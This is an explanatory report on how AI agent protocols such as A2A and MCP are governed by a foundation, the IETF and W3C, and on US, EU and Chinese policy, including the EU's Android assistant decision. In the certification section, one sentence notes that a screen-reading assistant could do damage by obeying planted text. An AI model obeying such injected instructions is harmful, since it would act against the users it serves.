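Website owners can refuse agents, but may admit one that follows a standard they trust. Engineers are writing such standards in two ways. A company can release a working protocol and later give it to an open-source foundation, which hosts the code and collects money for its upkeep, as happened with A2A and MCP. Or people from many companies can draft a protocol together in a standards body, under published rules. At the IETF, engineers have spent a year discussing whether to start a group on agent communication, and a smaller group hosted by W3C has been meeting since 2025.

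### From two companies to one foundation

In June 2025, two months after releasing A2A, Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic kept MCP for about a year, then gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new fund inside the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, to the AAIF, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an agent that developers run on their own computers.

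Just before the launch, The Information's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Agree to Develop Agent Standards Together* reported that Microsoft and Amazon would take part too. These companies compete hard, but they share the problem that an agent can't do much office work unless its maker and the makers of office software agree on how to connect the two.

AAIF's governing board handles the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. Each project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code, settle technical questions. Funds within the Linux Foundation usually give a board seat to each company that pays for the top membership tier. These companies therefore get a say in which projects are accepted and what they can spend, but no direct vote on technical questions such as message formats.

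The projects also differ in who makes decisions. MCP kept its existing maintainers when it moved, and its lead maintainers, who came from Anthropic, could veto the others' decisions. A2A has a steering committee with people from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, according to *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a Korean introduction to the protocol.

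In August 2026 A2A joined AAIF as a "Growth Stage" project. Both were already part of the Linux Foundation, but the move put A2A under the same board as MCP, which developers had often treated as its rival. The A2A Protocol announcement again describes the two as complementary. *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (Lane, 2026) reports that MCP's Agents Working Group became an interest group in October. MCP's working groups prepare changes to the protocol, while its interest groups discuss problems, so the change fits a division of labour with A2A, though it may have had other causes.

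### How neutral can it be?

The A2A project describes its new home as neutral and as protection from "single-vendor constraints". This is a fair claim with respect to Google, because Google is one of eight companies on the committee and A2A's licence lets anyone copy the specification and continue developing it without Google.

But a committee can be neutral between its members without being neutral towards everyone else. All eight companies sell cloud services, network equipment or business software, and no restaurant, consumer group or small assistant maker is on the committee. If the members favoured themselves, the most likely sign would be an omission from the protocol, which is hard to spot.

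Suppose a small company proposes that any marketplace that advertises support for A2A must let users add an outside agent by its address. Some committee members run agent marketplaces or might want to. They could reject the proposal on the respectable engineering grounds that a message protocol shouldn't regulate marketplaces. They could also reject it to protect their own business, and an outsider couldn't tell which reason motivated them.

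It's not obvious who else should pay, though. Gopher's licence fee shows the danger of having no outside funding. Large companies have the money, and they would lose a lot if the protocol broke. They also pay engineers to work on it full-time, which probably gives them more influence than their board seats do. A volunteer with one free evening a week can't keep up with a full-time team.

If the maintainers adopted a change that the foundation's largest funders opposed, that would be better evidence of neutrality than the membership list. AAIF is not quite a year old, so there has been little time for this to happen.

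### A year of meetings at the IETF

The IETF's effort grew out of a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which 125 people attended in person and about as many online. One of the two organisers argues for it in IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), using an example similar to the bistro. A visitor to Shenzhen asks an assistant for dinner, and the assistant must deal with another company's agent, perhaps OpenTable's, which needs some of the visitor's credentials but shouldn't have access to everything about her. The organiser thinks a standard shaped by many people usually spreads further than one vendor's work. HTTP and TCP/IP fit that pattern, but OSI had more participants than either and was less widely adopted.

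The plan changed as more people joined. In January 2026 Raggett, of W3C, described a draft charter with three products: a document explaining the overall framework, a protocol for long-running sessions, and a protocol for agents to work together. The last of these was expected to be based on A2A. In March a session in Shenzhen called CATALIST tried to survey all the competing efforts. Its organisers ruled out choosing between them, according to IETF's *Coordinating agent to agent list of efforts (catalist)*.

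On 17 May Suresh Krishnan of Cisco filed a formal request, *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), for a meeting on whether to create a working group, agentproto for short. The IETF approved the request on 11 June, and 368 people attended the meeting on 23 July, in Vienna and online.

Orie Steele, one of the chairs, used an AI agent to compile the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) from the note-takers' records. The minutes are still a draft, so some remarks may be attributed to the wrong speakers.

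### "Cancel the hotel, keep the flight"

The proponents, from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile, used a business trip to illustrate the problem. An assistant asks several agents to book parts of the trip, and some of them pass work on to others. The traveller then says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". That instruction has to reach every agent working on the hotel, ahead of any large files still in transit, without affecting the flight.

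HTTP has no way to represent the trip as a whole, and WebSockets can't shut down just one part of a connection. The proponents wanted a session protocol that would sit between A2A or MCP and the software that moves the data, and would track who is involved and what they are doing. They also wanted a framework document to explain how the protocol would fit with the IETF's work on identity, discovery and transport.

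Several experienced participants doubted that agents need this. Brian Trammell described agents as just programs talking to each other, and thought the only new thing was how quickly their connections change. Richard Barnes noted that none of the Internet's main protocols, such as those for email and web pages, supports pausing and resuming, and suspected that applications should handle it. Mark Nottingham asked why building context into the protocol would be better than managing it at each end.

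Nottingham's question brings back a dispute between the telephone and computer engineers on the OSI committee over how much the network should do. TCP/IP did well with a simple network, which somewhat weakens the case of those who want the network to do more, many of whom again work for telecoms and equipment companies. But the trip involves several parties who don't trust one another, and a program at one end can't see what happens three companies away.

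Stephen Farrell objected that the agents would have to pass along complicated information about who has authorised what, and nobody had shown that they could do so safely. He suggested letting others build a working example first and then filling the gaps. Even Cullen Jennings, a proponent, thought some of the uses might not be possible with reasonable security today. He took this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, where reviewers are strict about security and privacy.

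Ted Hardie suggested dropping the word "session" and describing the job as passing context safely between several parties. Several speakers liked this compromise, which might also reassure A2A's and MCP's developers that nobody was trying to replace their protocols. Trammell warned that AI researchers would misunderstand "context", which they use for the text a model can read at one time. At least two people asked the group to define "AI agent", and one of the proposal's supporters replied that the group wouldn't do so there.

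### What the room voted for

The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
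| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants favoured forming a group by three to one, but rejected its scope by a slightly higher ratio. At least 116 people must have voted for a group "with this charter" without agreeing that the charter's scope was correct. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, a proponent, offered one explanation, that a scope can be incomplete without being wrong.

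The discussion suggests that people wanted to change the charter in opposite directions. Farrell and Arnaud Taddei would have cut the framework, while Hardie wanted to write it first. Pamela Dingle raised possible additions, including how to revoke a session once it has started. Altanai Bisht wanted the protocol to help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls, which the charter excluded.

The last row of the table may matter most. Forty-two people offered to build something, while more than three times as many offered to write or review documents, even though "running code" is part of the organisation's motto. Forty-two would be plenty if they included people who work for the makers of the main assistants, but the published totals don't list employers.

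None of these votes was binding. Under the IETF's idea of rough consensus, a three-to-one majority isn't enough if the minority has raised a flaw that nobody has answered. Santosh Pallagatti may have raised one by asking why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild on a new layer when those protocols already handle sessions and context at scale. Jonathan Rosenberg had already argued that MCP's problems with sessions were evidence of the need for a new protocol. Five days later, MCP's developers released the version that dropped sessions. That would support Rosenberg if they found the problem too hard to solve inside their own protocol, or Pallagatti if they found that most servers could do without sessions.

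The meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised scope. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda for AUDIT, its session on records that both sides can check, listed agentproto as related work beside four established working groups. The effort was therefore still active, but the listing doesn't make agentproto a working group, and it is unclear whether it has received a charter. Even if it has, a finished standard is probably still years away.

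### The group at W3C

Gaowei Chang, who started the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), proposed W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* on 8 May 2025 with four supporters. The group aims to cover a broad range of topics: how agents find each other, prove their identity, describe themselves, exchange messages and keep them private. It meets every two weeks, and the documents on its page include ANP's white paper.

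The W3C community group plans to publish specifications, but these won't be W3C standards. Five people can start a community group, and anyone with a free W3C account can join. W3C says that hosting a group doesn't mean endorsing it, and that the group's views aren't necessarily those of W3C's members or staff.

To become a standard, a specification has to move to a working group, which W3C charters after consulting its members. The group publishes drafts for review, gathers evidence that independent products can implement them, and asks W3C's members to approve the result. The move also changes which patents members must license. In a community group, members license patents that cover their own contributions, and can choose to cover the whole specification. Members of a working group normally have to license, free of charge, any patent that the finished standard requires, unless they exclude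 it by a deadline.

Some community group specifications do become standards. WebAssembly, which lets browsers run compiled programs at high speed, started in a community group in 2015 and became a W3C standard in 2019. But the four main browser makers had backed it from early on. The agent group would need the same support from the makers of popular assistants, and several of those companies already sit on A2A's committee.

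### The rules side by side

| | AAIF | IETF | W3C working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each project's maintainers decide on the protocol; the board decides on money and new projects | Anyone may take part, and groups work by rough consensus; a steering group gives final approval | The group works by consensus; W3C's members review the result |
| Who pays | Member companies | Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a related charity | Member organisations |
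| Patents | Under A2A's licence, contributors license patents covering their own contributions for free | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know their side holds, but may charge for them | Participants license essential patents for free |
| Speed | A2A took 11 months from release to version 1.0 | Usually years | Usually years |

The IETF is the easiest body to take part in, because it has no corporate members and treats everyone as an individual. But an employer usually pays for the flights and working hours, so large companies are well represented there too. An outsider's main protection is that the chairs have to address a technical objection no matter who raises it. In a foundation, maintainers can close a suggestion with a short comment, although good projects don't do this routinely.

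Of the three patent rules, W3C's gives a bistro's software supplier the strongest assurance that it won't be charged patent fees later. The IETF's looser rule allows Hood to propose AGTP while he has patent applications pending, as long as he discloses them. None of the rules binds a patent holder who takes no part in any of the three organisations.

The foundation route is clearly faster, but its speed disrupts developers' work. Version 1.0 of A2A broke older clients, and the Agentic AI Foundation's post *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes MCP's July release as a break with the standard people had known. A slower committee might have avoided some of this disruption, but it might equally have spent three years perfecting MCP's sessions, whose faults became obvious only when people used them.

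Anyone can leave any of these efforts, but the consequences depend on who leaves. A company may copy A2A's code and develop its own version, usually under another name because the foundation keeps the trademark. Few people would notice if a small developer did this, but if Google, Microsoft and Amazon did it together, the foundation would lose much of the software people use. W3C faced this problem when the browser makers took their work on HTML elsewhere. The other participants therefore know that the firms with the most users have a kind of veto, whatever the voting rules.

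### How much do they overlap?

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two standards bodies than one might expect. Groups with similar descriptions are often solving different problems. For example, one IETF group, AIPREF, is writing a standard that lets publishers state whether AI companies may train on their pages. A separate group, Web Bot Auth, is responsible for checking who a visiting program belongs to.

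Much of the work on agents fits together in the same way. DAWN covers finding a named agent, and A2A and MCP cover what happens next. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related documents in July, including two that would carry MCP's messages over a newer transport system. Those two are evidently meant to build on MCP rather than replace it. Someone from MCP has also proposed a change to agentproto's charter, which one participant in Vienna took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

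The real overlap is in context. A2A already has a context ID, as Parisa Foroughi pointed out in Vienna, and the bistro booking used one. But suppose the dinner is for a party of forty and the bistro orders the cake from a bakery. The bakery needs to know about the nut allergy, but not the guest's name or the price the diner agreed to. The ID alone doesn't specify what the bistro's agent should pass on, or what the bakery's agent may do with that information. Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what such an ID means, which A2A doesn't do, and let A2A adopt the definition. That would be a much smaller job than writing a whole session protocol.

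W3C's community group overlaps more with other groups, because it covers discovery, identity and messages, and groups with more members are working on each of those. Its best contribution may be ANP's method for agents with no prior contact to identify themselves, if one of the larger projects adopts it.

The efforts also attract different firms. Of the five companies that presented the agentproto proposal, only Cisco has a seat on A2A's committee. Cisco also started AGNTCY and helped with ARD. A big company can easily join several efforts in case one of them succeeds, so a long list of supporters is weak evidence of which protocol they will choose. The names don't suggest close coordination either. Branscombe counts three unrelated protocols called ACP: IBM's, the one from OpenAI and Stripe for payments, and one that connects coding agents to programmers' editors.

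### What would make firms agree?

Suppose two assistant makers each earn £4 million a year from their own protocol. If both used the same protocol, far more businesses would connect. The firm whose protocol was adopted would earn £10 million a year. The other would earn only £7 million, because it would have to rewrite its software and would always hear about changes late. Both would gain from agreeing, but each would wait for the other to give way.

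Giving the winning protocol to a foundation helps with this kind of quarrel. The owner loses some of its head start, so the split might become £9 million and £8 million, and the other firm has less reason to hold out. Similar reasoning may explain why IBM merged its protocol into A2A after Google gave A2A away. Donating the protocol isn't always necessary, though. OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP months before Anthropic gave it to the foundation.

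Suppose a third firm earns £12 million from a closed network. It would lose money by joining the shared network even if everyone adopted its protocol, so no foundation or voting rule would give it a reason to join. It might still sit on the committee while admitting only the agents it chose to its own network. Firms can therefore agree on a protocol much more easily than they can agree to open their networks, and the arguments in Vienna were only about the protocol.

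Large customers can press vendors to adopt a shared standard. If a manufacturer refuses to buy software without A2A support, vendors that don't offer it lose sales. ARPA applied similar pressure when it forced its contractors onto TCP/IP. Individual diners can't do this on their own. Tests that any developer can run would also help, because they would show buyers whether two products work together. A narrow scope would help too, since firms can agree on what one identifier means without settling who controls the whole conversation.

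The owner of a closed marketplace doesn't need to agree on standards with anyone. One team can decide what happens when a traveller cancels the hotel, put the rule into every agent's contract and have it working within weeks. For a bistro that wants bookings this winter, this speed is a serious advantage over waiting for a committee that took eight months to reach a vote on whether to begin. But if the owner later changes the rule, the bistro has no meeting where it can object.

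## What can governments do, and what have they done?

In the previous section's example, one firm earned £12 million from a closed network and could earn at most £10 million by joining a shared one. A government that wants the firm to join has to make up the £2 million difference. Its options, from least to most forceful, are to bring firms together and fund shared work, publish technical guidance, buy only products that follow a standard, police the committees that write standards, or make interoperability a legal duty. The United States has mostly used the first two, the European Union has imposed a legal duty, and China is moving from guidance towards one.

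### Meetings and money

On 17 February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that writes technical guidance, launched a programme on AI agents that places no binding requirements on companies. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promises to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on security and identity. It holds meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards. The National Science Foundation supports open-source agent protocols through an existing grant programme, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

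NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, announced the programme. By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

Meetings help firms that already want to agree. Two assistant makers, each waiting for the other to give way, may settle more easily with a neutral host, and a grant can pay for compatibility tests that neither would fund alone. The £12 million firm has little reason to attend, except to learn what its rivals are planning. Public support can also keep a bad protocol alive, as happened with OSI.

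### Guidance

NIST's most detailed work on agents concerns identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply OAuth and similar standards to agents. The draft was open for comment until 2 April. It covers agents that work inside an organisation, for example on calendars or software, and leaves agents "from untrusted sources" for a possible later stage. A diner's assistant that contacts a bistro belongs to this second group. Starting with the easier case is sensible, but the guidance will help least with agents from outside an organisation, which are the ones an open network most needs guidance on.

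NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, accepts that consumers' agents are harder, because a business has almost no control over them and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has handed over her password. The post recommends giving each agent its own credentials, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. It also warns against asking people to approve everything, because they soon start clicking "allow" without reading. A confirmation message may therefore not make every £20 deposit safe.

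On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its advice on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. The project had planned to use this advice. A second blog post, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. The project is meant to end with a practice guide containing worked examples, but the guide still seems some way off.

Guidance makes it cheaper for a small company to do the right thing and gives courts and insurers a benchmark for judging a careless company. But guidance goes out of date. The February draft listed MCP among the standards to use, and MCP dropped its sessions five months later.

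The EU's main standards programme for AI supports its AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on matters such as risk management and record-keeping in high-risk systems. These standards don't define how one company's agent should communicate with another's. They are voluntary, but a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, which is a strong incentive to follow it. The EU could use the same method for agent protocols.

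### Buying power

A government can also refuse to buy agents that don't work with agents outside their own network. The closed firm would earn more by opening its network if that were the only way to win public contracts that added £3 million a year to its profits.

ARPA's order to use TCP/IP succeeded, while the Commerce Department's order to buy OSI products failed. This suggests that a government should wait until a protocol works before making it a condition of sale. A2A and MCP would both count as working protocols.

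A seller could still offer the government an open version of its product and keep the consumer version closed. Governments buy a lot of office software but few consumer services such as restaurant bookings, so the pressure would fall mainly on business software firms, which already have the most reason to support A2A.

Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a purchasing rule for agent protocols. American agencies aren't ready for one that covers identity. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

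### Competition law in the committee room

Rivals who meet to write a standard could also use the meeting to fix prices or shut out a newcomer. American and European competition law generally allows them to cooperate if the process is open, nobody has to adopt the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a fire-safety association's vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The court ruled that antitrust law could apply to the steel-pipe makers, even though many local governments copied the association's code into law.

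The threat of a similar case gives A2A's committee a reason to record why it rejects a proposal, such as the hypothetical rule that marketplaces must let users add an outside agent by its address. But the steel makers were unusually blatant. It is much harder to challenge a committee that has a plausible engineering reason for leaving something out, and a lawsuit can outlast a protocol's useful life. Too much legal risk could also stop competitors from discussing useful commercial terms, including what a deposit means.

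Competition law can prevent companies from abusing a standards committee, but it may still not open any company's marketplace to competitors, because American law rarely requires a company to help its rivals.

### What happened when WhatsApp had to open

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does require this of "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and consumers. Under Article 7, a gatekeeper must let other messaging services connect to its own service's basic functions, on request and free of charge, as the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* explains. The duty first covered texts and files sent between two people. It expanded to group chats two years after the Commission named the gatekeeper, and will expand to voice and video calls after four years.

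The interoperability duty in the EU's Digital Markets Act applied to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger from 7 March 2024. Meta (2024) set technical and security conditions for outside services and limited the connection to users who had opted in. It published its terms for Messenger in September 2024. The EU's telecoms regulators reviewed the terms for both services in BEREC (2025). Meta named the first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, only in November 2025, in *Messaging Interoperability* (2025).

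BirdyChat, a Latvian app for professionals, opened to everyone in Europe in May 2026, 26 months after the duty began. PPC Land (2026) reports that its connection to WhatsApp was the first completed under the law, and that 50,000 people had joined the app's waiting list. Nobody seems to have published how many people send messages between the two apps. *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* (Lee, 2026) cites a regulator's figure that 93% of people in Germany use WhatsApp, so even 50,000 BirdyChat users would be a tiny fraction of WhatsApp's users in Germany alone.

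David Lee, a columnist for a Swiss online shop, calls the arrangement useless in its current form. He was writing only six weeks after BirdyChat's launch, but the causes of the slow start may persist. WhatsApp is free, so someone who prefers another app can install both. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, declined to connect. BirdyChat users also can't reach friends on WhatsApp who haven't turned on messages from other apps.

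The mandate therefore produced a working connection, but there is no sign yet that it has weakened WhatsApp. A mandate might work better for agents, because a bistro earns money from each booking and so has more reason to connect than a messaging app's users do. Diners also have a reason to want connection, since using two assistants means splitting their diary and preferences between them. But deposits and cancellations are much harder to handle correctly between strangers than text messages, which would give a reluctant company more technical reasons for delay.

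A duty gives the closed firm a financial reason to comply if the expected penalty is more than £2 million a year. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is ample. The example of messaging suggests that the greater danger is that a company will obey the law but change very little.

### Android and rival assistants

The Commission has since applied the DMA to AI assistants. On 16 July 2026 it adopted a decision about Android, Google's phone operating system, which about 60% of European mobile users have. People could already install rival assistants, but only Google's Gemini could use many of the phone's functions. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals, free of charge and on terms as good as its own. They include waking an assistant by voice, seeing what is on the screen, and running in the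 background.

Two of the features matter most for booking a table. One lets an assistant call functions that an app has chosen to offer, much like MCP tools. The other lets it operate an app in a hidden window by imitating the user. The Commission gives the example of ordering food from a restaurant. Google must open nearly all the features by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

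This would help a small company's assistant compete with Gemini on a phone, but it wouldn't create a web of agents. The decision binds only Google, so a booking platform could presumably still try to block the assistant, as Amazon has. It also doesn't require Google to make Gemini work with a bistro's agent. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Search, Maps and Android among the Google services with DMA duties, but not Gemini. The DMA article behind the decision covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems. If the Commission added a large assistant to the list, it could perhaps require the maker to give outside service agents the same access as the maker's own services.

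A second decision on the same day requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Companies whose chatbots offer search can apply for access. The data could help a new discovery service learn which results people find useful, though it wouldn't give the service a restaurant's reviews.

Both decisions are legally binding. They can't lead directly to fines, but the Commission can open a separate investigation if Google disobeys. Google has challenged both at the EU's General Court, citing privacy and security, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews reported the challenge on 29 September in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). A decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

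### Who certifies the competitors?

Five of the 11 features, including the two useful for booking, are open only to assistants that pass a certification scheme. Google must publish its final terms by 1 May 2027 and assess each application within four weeks. The Commission says that the criteria must be objective and that independent bodies will take part.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that Google still runs the scheme. Google sets the details of vague conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and approves the certifiers. It can also suspend a rival temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability.

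Some screening is easy to justify, because an assistant that reads the screen and acts in other apps could do a lot of damage if it obeyed planted text. But Google competes with the developers whose assistants it screens. A laboratory chosen and paid independently of Google could run the same tests.

The analysis also finds that the final decision is harder to check than the April draft. The draft would have made Google publish regular progress reports, but under the final decision most of them become public only if the Commission asks. For several features, the Commission replaced a duty to provide a particular kind of API with a duty to achieve a result. Google can therefore improve its design without asking permission, but outside developers, who could have tested a required API by calling it, may argue for months about whether a result is "equally effective".

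### China's agent standards

China has gone further than the EU or the United States in writing the protocol itself. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In a translation reposted by Coinlive, the authorities call for promoting a domestic Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) and for mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport.

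The national standards agency announced a seven-part series, GB/Z 185-2026, on 26 June. It covers overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. The series therefore covers the functions of both A2A and MCP, and adds an identity system that neither has. The "Z" marks it as a guiding technical document, which companies don't have to follow.

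SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from an office that follows Chinese standards on behalf of European organisations, reports that the agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Every agent operating in China might then need one. It is unclear whether planned standards for auditing and trading between agents will also be mandatory.

Under the series, an agent applies to a registration provider, which verifies it, opens an account and allocates it a unique code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact, as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains. A bistro in Hangzhou would know that every agent contacting it was registered, and the authorities would find it easier to trace a fraudster. But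 the developer of a home-made assistant would need a registration provider's approval before the assistant could ask about opening hours, which A2A does not require.

More than 70 companies helped write the series. *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, an anonymous digest, reports an open-source release of AIP and a trial with 18 organisations, including the food delivery company Meituan. If the digest is accurate, China has working code as well as a specification.

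### Could agents split along national lines?

Chinese and Western engineers do meet. Companies from both sides jointly proposed the IETF's agentproto group, and Alipay presented its work on connecting agents at W3C's members' meeting in Hangzhou in April (Alipay's *Exploration and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026)). But they don't share control of the protocols that already run:

| Effort | Participants from China | Participants from the US and Europe |
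|---|---|---|
| A2A's steering committee | None | Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow |
| The agentproto proposal at the IETF | Alibaba, China Mobile, Huawei | Cisco, Nokia |
| The reported trial of GB/Z 185 | Meituan, Didi, Lenovo and others | None named |

Some Chinese proposals at the IETF also resemble the national design. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes gateways that register and authenticate agents, and *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) also builds on a gateway. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so these drafts show what their authors want but are weak evidence of what the IETF will accept.

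SESEC thinks China will probably test its protocols at home and then propose them to international bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU would suit a country that wants states to have more say than they get at the IETF, because governments are its full members. Flanagan lists the ITU's standards arm among the organisations working on AI. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, and none for connecting agents seems to be in wide use.

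Neither the United States nor China presents its work as purely technical. NIST's announcement includes the phrase "cementing U.S. dominance", which gives Chinese companies little encouragement to adopt the result. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that China blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus just over two weeks before the May guidelines.

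Different message formats would be a manageable problem, because software can translate between AIP and A2A. Different rules about which agents may communicate are harder to overcome. Suppose a visitor from London wants to book a restaurant table in Hangzhou, and the identity codes have become mandatory. A translator could put her assistant's request into AIP, but it couldn't register the assistant. She would probably have to go through a registered Chinese intermediary, which could charge a fee and see where she was eating.

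Governments also sometimes drop a planned mandate. China announced in 2003 that wireless devices would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, but suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections. It may be less willing to back down on a standard for agents, since Chinese companies now make many of them and foreign companies have little share of the Chinese assistant market to lose.

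### Should governments leave it to industry?

The best argument for leaving standards to industry is that nobody knows enough yet to fix them in law. If a government had made MCP's sessions compulsory in 2025, developers would have needed a change in the law to remove them. Regulation is also slow, even when it goes well. The Commission opened its Android case in January 2026, and users may wait until August 2027 for the first results. A2A reached version 1.0 in much less time. The Android decision could also tempt Google to launch new functions later in Europe, because it requires Google to give rivals each new function of the listed features as soon as its own services get it.

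Forcing marketplace owners to open up could also weaken their safety screening. And it isn't clear that any assistant is dominant enough to need such a rule, since even ChatGPT attracted few merchants to Instant Checkout.

But industry-led standards don't solve the problem of the £12 million firm. Google already supported A2A while Gemini had almost exclusive access to parts of Android, and only a binding decision set a date for sharing them. Waiting is also risky. By the time the EU required WhatsApp to open to other services, nearly everyone's friends already used it, so a right to connect was worth little to a newcomer. If the market for assistants develops the same way, a duty imposed in 2032 may come too late to matter.

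The two positions are compatible if a law specifies a right without specifying the protocol. For instance, a government could require only the makers of the largest assistants to let users add any service agent by its address, provided the agent passes published safety tests run by an independent laboratory. Engineers could still change or replace A2A. A regulator could check compliance by making test bookings with restaurants that have no contract with the assistant's maker.

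Even this rule could disappoint, as WhatsApp's did, because the maker's default list would still determine where most diners ate. A stricter rule could regulate the default list too, but officials would then have to judge whether an assistant had a good reason to recommend one bistro over another.
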